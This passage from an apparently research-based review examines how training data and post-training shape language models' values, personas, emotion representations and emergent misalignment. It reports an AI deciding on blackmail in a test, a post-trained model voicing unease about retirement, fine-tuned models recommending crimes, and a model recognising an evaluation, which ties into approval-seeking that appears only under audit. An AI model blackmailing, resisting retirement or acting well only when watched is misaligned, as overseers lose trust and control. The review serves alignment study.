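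The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One version had reflections throughout pretraining, another had the same reflections only in midtraining, and a third had none. A fourth learned nothing from the harmful documents. All four had the same post-training on replies in the style of the reflections.

The dilemmas used to measure values were not part of the training. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them, even though doing so could keep the drug from patients. Models trained with reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while all the others favoured learning and creativity. They also chose risky actions less often. Adding reflections only in midtraining did not produce this shift, but it was enough to make the model resist jailbreaks,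 which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding documents late captured most of the benefit. The two studies used different texts and tests, but some of the disagreement may come from how closely the tests matched the training documents. Tice and colleagues tested the same kind of choices that their documents covered, while Minder and colleagues tested dilemmas that their documents had not targeted. Early text may matter more for values that have to extend to unfamiliar situations. On Minder and colleagues' dilemmas, the advantage of starting early also grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model, trained on 100 billion tokens, to 19 points in the larger one, although two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

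*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing care itself. Brazilek and Tidmarsh took Llama 3.1 8B, an already trained model, and trained it further on roughly 2,500 synthetic documents that associated concern for animals with successful institutions and helpful AI systems but never told the reader to care about animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

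On 26 questions about animal welfare, the copy trained on documents scored 76.8% and the one trained on answers scored 40.4%. The documents had a large advantage, however, because they contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The gap also shrank quickly with ordinary instruction training. The scores were 47.9% and 41.7% after 2,500 samples, and 52.2% and 51.7% after 5,000, when the difference was no longer significant.

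In a separate comparison, models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, even after ordinary instruction training. The animal documents did not mention people, so Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that training on them strengthened a general representation of compassion. They may be right, but they did not probe for one. The model might instead have learned to mention welfare whenever a question involves a possible victim, and the language model that graded the answers would have given those answers higher scores. The effect in the first comparison also faded quickly, which is another reason to doubt that such documents reliably change what a model cares about.

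### Removing a subject

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical knowledge while trying to keep related knowledge, such as biology. A classifier marked individual medical tokens, since a passage about something else may contain a few medical words. In one version, the model could read these tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

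The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering became more effective as the models grew. In the largest model, replacing medical tokens raised the loss on medical text to a level that a model trained on unfiltered text could reach with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and the corresponding figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exams, and their scores in other subjects changed little.

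Rathi and Radford also probed their filtered models, which the studies of AI conduct did not do. A linear probe could still distinguish medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as in an unfiltered model, and the small gap closed as the models grew. But probes did poorly at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease. They infer that the models had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, but not the distinctions within medicine.

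Some kinds of control required only that the subject be unfamiliar to the model. When the researchers taught the models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The model trained without medical documents had trouble distinguishing medical questions from others.

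An alternative is to let the model learn a subject but confine it to parameters that developers can later switch off. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this for biology in a model trained on Wikipedia. Their method treats three kinds of text differently:

- **Text labelled as biology** runs through the whole network but changes only the reserved parameters.
- **Text labelled as something else** runs with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the network learns to manage without them.
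- **Unlabelled text** runs through and changes the whole network as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. This removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at the same performance on other subjects, but reaching that performance took about 6% more computing power. In a simpler experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, even unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved parameters. The method therefore tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering, where a missed document can change parameters throughout the network.

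In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues used a similar idea to give one model several removable modules. They tested it on story topics and then on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had about the same effect as training a separate model without text on that subject.

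Neither team tried to confine a social concept, which would probably be harder. Nuclear physics appears in fairly few documents and has its own vocabulary, whereas fear and intention appear in novels, court reports and customer complaints. If a developer reserved parameters for "intention", the model might have to use them for almost any story.

### Losing the concept with the tendency

Removing text about cruelty could make a model less likely to produce cruelty but also less able to recognise it. Li and colleagues found that models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text without intervention, but were also better at identifying it. In Andreas's terms, learning to estimate whether a writer is malicious would do little to improve a model's predictions if its training text included no malicious writers.

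Rathi and Radford's results seem to conflict with this, because their models could still recognise medical text after filtering. They attribute the difference to vocabulary. Filtering leaves many medical terms unfamiliar, but toxic text often uses ordinary words in a hostile way, and the model has learned those words elsewhere. Manipulation and cruelty are more like toxicity in this respect, since a threat such as "I know where your children go to school" contains no unusual words.

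Despite this tension, developers can still filter harmful text or add commentary to it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the filtered models that received good examples throughout training did slightly better than the unfiltered ones that received the same examples (4.2% against 9.2% before post-training). But the added documents often described an AI that considered misconduct and rejected it, so the filtered models could still learn what misconduct involves. Minder and colleagues kept harmful documents and added commentary, and their model followed the principles better than one that had learned nothing from those documents.

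Adding context to the training text is therefore a plausible way to weaken a tendency without losing the concept, but nobody has shown that this happens inside the model. The best evidence would come from comparing models trained on filtered, unfiltered and annotated text, and probing each for the concept of deception or cruelty to see whether it remains when the behaviour changes.

### Training without emotional language

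The most informative experiment on where emotion concepts come from would be to train a model on text without emotional language and then look for those concepts in it. No one appears to have done this. Li and colleagues come close by varying the toxic text in the training data and probing for toxicity, but their clean text still contained plenty of ordinary anger and contempt.

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) studied a rare grammatical pattern in phrases such as "a beautiful five days", where "a" comes before a plural. Models trained on a small corpus judged such phrases correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. New models trained without the 2,448 examples the researchers had detected were still correct about 47% of the time, so they must have learned much of the pattern from related phrases. A model might similarly learn something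 like fear from text about people who run, hide and check the locks.

An emotion experiment would need several versions of the same corpus:

| Change to the training text | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Replace emotion words with placeholders | Whether the concept depends on its names |
| Keep emotion words but don't train the model to predict them | Whether predicting those words is what builds the concept |
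| Remove whole emotional passages, named or not | Whether the concept can form from other kinds of text |
| Remove the same amount of unemotional text | Whether any loss comes from having less data |

Replacing only the emotion words would leave the associations that Barenholtz found in the rest of a passage. Researchers would therefore need to train static vectors on each reduced corpus and compare them with the model trained on the same text.

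Removing whole passages would be more demanding. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) classified 10 million web documents by emotion and found that most were neutral or happy, with many others spread across the remaining emotions. Removing only angry, fearful and sad passages might leave most of the web intact, but it would probably remove much of the fiction and personal writing that also teaches a model about beliefs and intentions. If probes for emotion then failed, the cause might be that the model had seen less text about people in general. A better control would remove unemotional stories and conversations rather than just any unemotional text.

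Keeman's vignettes, which evoke emotions without naming them, could be used to test the probes. A probe should distinguish fear from anger as well as emotional vignettes from neutral ones, because a filtered model might separate emotional from neutral text just by treating the emotional text as unfamiliar, as Rathi and Radford's models seem to have done with medicine. Steering would then show whether the model uses the difference between fear and anger. A model that had never learned the word "afraid" couldn't name the emotion, but steering along its fear direction might still make the model write a character who backs away from a door.

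Deciding which passages count as emotional is a bigger obstacle than cost. To find every frightened character, a classifier has to recognise fear from what characters do, even when the text doesn't name it. Any passages it misses could teach the model the concept the researchers are trying to withhold. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, and a first test could use much smaller ones.

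## Before and after post-training: from knowing a concept to acting on it

Anthropic reports that the "desperate" direction became active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for two different characters during the blackmail test. Its activation first rose while the model processed emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about the affair, and rose again when the model, writing as the assistant Alex, reasoned about how little time was left and decided on blackmail. Pretraining gives a model a reason to represent the executive's desperation, because this helps it predict what a desperate person writes next. But it is not obvious why pretraining would lead that representation to guide the model's own choices, since the model has no character of its own in the pretraining text.

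Post-training gives the model a character to play, the assistant. Researchers can compare the model before and after post-training to find out how much of that character it had already learned.

### Claude before and after

Anthropic compared the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the finished assistant on neutral questions and on emotionally difficult messages, such as one from a user who has stopped talking to most people and relies on the assistant instead. Anthropic measured the emotion directions at the colon after "Assistant", where their activity predicts the tone of the reply.

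The two models' emotional profiles correlated at *r* = 0.83 on the neutral prompts and *r* = 0.67 on the difficult ones. Squaring these correlations, the base model's profile accounts for about 69% of the variation in the finished model's profile on neutral prompts, but only 45% on difficult ones. Much of the pattern therefore predates post-training, though less of it survives in difficult situations, which matter most for an assistant's character.

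Post-training shifted the profile in nearly the same way on both sets of prompts (*r* = 0.90), though somewhat more on the difficult ones. Directions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" became more active, while "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" became less active, an overall move towards lower valence and arousal. When a user asked about Anthropic possibly retiring the model, the base model replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision, while the post-trained model said there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

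The correlation of 0.90 does not by itself show that the change was emotional. If post-training changed the activations at that colon in the same way for every prompt, the shift along each emotion direction would also be the same for every prompt. The correlation would then be nearly perfect even if the change reflected something else, such as a more formal style. The published replies did become more sober, which is some evidence of an emotional change, but Anthropic took them from prompts on which the directions had shifted a lot, so they may not be typical.

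The researchers also used the same emotion directions for both models, which assumes that each direction kept its meaning through post-training. If activity along the "gloomy" direction came to reflect restrained prose, the assistant would look gloomier than it was. Anthropic points to other signs that representations stay stable through post-training but did not measure whether these directions had changed.

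The base model's preferences among the 64 activities closely matched the finished assistant's, except that the finished assistant consistently ranked misaligned and unsafe activities lower. So the preference for being trusted or helping someone was largely present before post-training, which added much of the aversion to causing harm. But even the base model described itself as an assistant that Anthropic had created to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". Its pretraining text almost certainly included material about AI assistants, so we can't tell from this model what training on ordinary human writing alone would produce.

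### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), offers an explanation that builds on Andreas's account of how models infer a writer's beliefs and aims. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and adjusts its traits. Minder and colleagues define a persona as the characteristics of a speaker, such as values and style, that persist across documents. On this account, the model uses the same machinery for the Assistant's desperation or kindness as it does for every other character's.

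The account also predicts how training will generalise. For any training example, a researcher can ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in other situations too. Marks and colleagues compare this to updating probabilities on evidence:

new odds of malice = old odds × *p*(answer | malicious) / *p*(answer | well-meaning)

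Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of malice start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious programmer inserts a security flaw ten times as often as a well-meaning one. One flawed answer raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 9%, a second to about 50%, and a third to about 91%. If the user has asked for flawed code to use in a class on security, both kinds of programmer would supply it, so the ratio between their rates is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

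Training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but experiments have produced the same pattern. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code. It then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

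A model can also learn a character's habits from descriptions alone. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training text included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model used German when a prompt told it to respond as Pangolin.

### Traits that predate the assistant

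If post-training selects a character, the relevant traits should already exist in the base model, and strengthening them should affect the assistant. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* is named for patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, these include directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Prompts and training data can both shift a model along these directions.

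Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of such directions in checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They had each checkpoint continue passages about a character who intends to cause harm and passages about a harmless one, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. Directions that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the direction for humour developed much more slowly than the one for evil. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to their final versions, but they still steered the finished assistant.

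These directions, which came from third-person stories, changed how the assistant answered users. A model can therefore apply what it has learned about someone else's cruelty to its own replies. However, the researchers induced this effect, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens without intervention.

After the first stage of post-training, in which the model learned from example replies, steering with the directions for evil or sycophancy was at least as effective as before. It became less effective after the next stage, preference training, which therefore weakened the link between these traits and the assistant's behaviour without removing the traits.

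The assistant's default character also seems to come partly from pretraining. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found an "Assistant Axis" in several models' activations. The default assistant lies at one end of this axis, near helpful, professional human characters. The same axis exists in the base models, where it appears to represent people of that kind. Steering a post-trained model towards the other end made it respond as if it were not an AI assistant, and emotional conversations could also move it away from its default character.

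### Villains in the training text

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the traits behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They trained copies of the model, each on 6,000 answers from a single field such as health, law or car maintenance. Some copies learned from good answers and others from bad ones. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active in the copies trained on bad answers.

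"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" identified the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misconduct. The strongest, called the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others are active on sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in copies that had become misaligned through fine-tuning. The change in its activity after fine-tuning also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

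This fits the idea that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a villainous character the model had already learned in pretraining. The method favours that conclusion, though, because the autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text and could easily have missed something that fine-tuning created.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for manipulation and sarcasm and weakened those for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. In Gemma 3 27B, steering along a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Only about a fifth of the features the researchers picked as promising could produce misalignment, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

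They then searched a million web documents for the text that activated these features most. The results were full of villains, domination and harmful uses of power. The models reliably misbehaved after training on questions and answers that a language model had written from this material, but not after training on the documents themselves.

One possible explanation is character selection, since a harmful answer in the assistant's turn is evidence about the assistant, whereas a story about a tyrant is evidence about the tyrant. Vetter and colleagues point out that phrasing typical of language models could also explain the result, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Either way, the result suggests that a model can learn a lot about villains without its assistant starting to act like them.

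### A character that doesn't quite hold together

Models trained on harmful material often don't behave as consistently as a single malicious character would. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material and asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. Versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one, although the legal and security versions gave harmful answers about as often as the first group.

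Weckauff and colleagues conclude that different kinds of training produce different characters. A consistently deceitful character would also claim to be good, so self-descriptions alone can't rule one out. But a preliminary analysis found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles, which suggests that training can change one without much effect on the other. An assistant's account of its own values is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave.

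Harmful training can also damage a model's ability to play other characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a moral values questionnaire as 100 different people, on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers, compared with 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Some of this loss of nuance therefore comes from fine-tuning of any kind, but insecure code made it much worse. This suggests that the training did more than change which character the assistant played, since that change alone should not have affected how the model played the 100 others.

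### Control during fine-tuning

Inoculation prompting is meant to teach a model a narrow lesson without changing its whole character. It adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that complying is no longer a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code in this way did not become broadly misaligned.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tried to block the change inside the network. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Differences from four unrelated fields, including medicine and programming, overlapped far more than expected by chance.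 Nadaf then deleted the directions they shared while the model trained on harmful material.

The table compares several attempts at control. In each case, "misaligned" refers to answers outside the field of the harmful training.

| Method | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the toxic persona feature (Wang and colleagues) | Activity rose when 5% of the training examples were bad, before tests found any misaligned answers | The researchers already knew which feature to watch |
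| Retrain on good answers (Wang and colleagues) | About 120 examples of secure code left 0.1% of answers misaligned, and a similar amount of good health advice left 0.5% | After longer retraining, the model given health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one given secure code |
| Steer along persona features (Vetter and colleagues) | Misaligned answers fell to about 1% in the best cases | Features that cause misalignment don't always remove it |
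| Delete persona directions during training (Nadaf) | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero | The model no longer learned the narrow behaviour either |
| Edit the weights after training (Nadaf) | The tendency remained | In one case, about 97% of the deleted pattern formed again |

Preventing the change during training worked better than removing it afterwards, but Nadaf's method also interfered with learning the narrow lesson. The model may have been able to learn that lesson only by taking on a reckless character, which the method blocked. The deleted directions might also carry something more general that the model needs in order to learn from such examples.

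Another of Nadaf's results supports character selection. When a fixed amount of harmful data was spread across four fields, it caused more misalignment than the fields' separate effects could explain, as one would expect if bad advice on several subjects is stronger evidence of a bad adviser. But Nadaf could not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code presented as material for a security course. The first training step differed in the expected direction, but only slightly. The account may work less well for smaller models, which often show weaker emergent misalignment.

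### Playing a part or adopting its beliefs

A model can speak as Aristotle without storing Aristotle's astronomy as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested how far different kinds of training change what a model treats as true, as well as what it says. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then applied them to claims that a historical figure would have believed, such as the claim that light waves travel through an aether. They also presented a claim as the model's own statement, challenged it, and checked whether the model defended it. In a third test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

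The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful narrow training | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Character training starts from a written description of the character. The model learns to prefer replies that fit the description, then trains on reflections it writes in that role. This is closer to how companies shape an assistant than a role-play prompt is, and it had a much larger effect on behaviour than on the probe. The last row used different claims, so it is not directly comparable with the others. The shift of 0.28 is for statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities.

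These results suggest that "it is only playing a character" can be roughly true after one kind of training and misleading after another. But they concern belief, and a model could take on a character's beliefs without taking on the character's concern for others. The results also bear on the Claude comparison, because researchers can't assume that a direction keeps its meaning when training changes a model's character. After harmful training, the cosine between the old and new truth directions was only about 0.58.

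### Does representing care lead to caring?

Everyone in this dispute can accept that models represent care. They disagree about whether an assistant built from that representation will act as a caring person would in situations its training never covered.

Supporters of character selection have a good argument that kindness learned in post-training might carry over to new situations. To predict a good nurse's behaviour, a model has to represent what the nurse would do with an angry patient, on an unfamiliar ward or when nobody is watching. Fiction also contains nurses who are kind only in front of the doctor, so distinguishing the two helps the model predict what each will do. If post-training consistently rewards kind and honest replies, it should favour the nurse who is kind even when nobody is watching. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can spread a trait widely, and Wang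 and colleagues found that good behaviour could spread in the same way.

The sceptics' best reply is that post-training never measures care. It rewards replies that a person or another model judges to be good. A caring assistant gives positive weight to *u*, the benefit to someone, as in the scoring rule described earlier. A second assistant could put *a*, the approval it expects, in place of *u*:

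score = *w* × *a* + other considerations.

If benefit and approval point to the same reply in almost every training example, training can't reliably distinguish an assistant that aims to help the user from one that aims to please them. The assistant that aims to please can still represent the user's benefit perfectly, because knowing what helps people is useful for pleasing them. One argument for expecting the caring assistant is that a caring character is the simpler and more familiar pattern for a model trained on human text, though flatterers and people who act for show are familiar from that text too.

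Sceptics add that human empathy has causes that models lack. People evolved in groups where helping relatives passed on shared genes, and their brains are similar enough that one person's distress can evoke something like it in another. A language model learned from what people wrote, without going through these processes itself. One reply is that a disposition can outlast its original cause and spread by other means. People care about strangers and animals as well as relatives, and training a model to predict human behaviour might reproduce that disposition without the evolutionary history.

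Anthropic's results don't favour a simple version of either view. Claude's representation of another speaker's anger resembles "sorry" more than anger, so Claude seems to be working out a suitable response more than sharing the feeling. But a good doctor can care about a patient without sharing their panic, so the lack of mirrored emotion doesn't show that Claude lacks concern.

Another objection compares the assistant to an actor. Someone who plays a devoted nurse for years may be convincing and still have no wish to make sacrifices for a real patient. The comparison assumes that someone with other interests is playing the role. Marks and colleagues think a base model may be more like a simulator with no aims of its own, in which case the character's aims would be the only ones present. They are unsure whether this remains true after post-training, and think it could become less true as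 companies do more post-training.

In one experiment, a user says that a coin toss will decide whether the model gets an easy probability problem or a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model then has to continue the user's message, not write the assistant's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across variants of this test, its base model usually wrote the two results about equally often. The assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. A supporter may take this to suggest that the aversion to harm is more than a performance, while a sceptic may take it to suggest that post-training has created something beyond the character, whose aims nobody has specified.

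A model's character is easy to change, which is a problem for supporters in any case. Even if an assistant gives weight to people's interests, it may stop doing so after further training. Training on a few thousand examples of bad advice can displace a model's helpful character, and about 120 good examples can largely restore it. Minder and colleagues also worry that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may inherit values its developers never intended.

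### Choices that would separate the two views

The two scoring rules should lead to different behaviour when benefit and approval conflict. Suppose an assistant working alone on a housing charity's accounts discovers that it overcharged some tenants by mistake. Correcting the error will make it miss a deadline, and the tenants will never find out if it doesn't. An assistant that gives weight to the tenants' interests is likely to correct the error in most cases, while one that seeks approval is likely to do so mainly when it expects someone to check.

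Researchers could vary the harm to the tenants, the cost of correcting the mistake and the chance of an audit, one at a time. It would be evidence of care if the assistant's choices changed with the harm and hardly at all with the chance of an audit, and evidence of approval-seeking if they changed with the chance of an audit. Researchers could also test this in situations where help is unwelcome, such as when a warning will annoy the user, who will never learn that it was right.

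These choices would be more informative if researchers also took internal measurements. If steering reduced the rate of correction, they would need to check whether the model still recognised the harm to the tenants. They could also repeat the test after unrelated fine-tuning to see how long the disposition lasts.

Sceptics can object that the most important cases are those in which an AI system has enough power to ignore people, and nobody can safely test those cases directly. Supporters can reply that care which would fail in those cases should show signs of failing earlier, in long simulations where the model has a lot of freedom and the stakes are limited, because it would be a strange coincidence if the first failure came just when people could no longer correct it.

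That reply works only if the model can't distinguish the simulation from a real situation. The final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the blackmail test as an evaluation. An approval-seeking assistant that recognised the housing test as an evaluation would correct the tenants' accounts every time.
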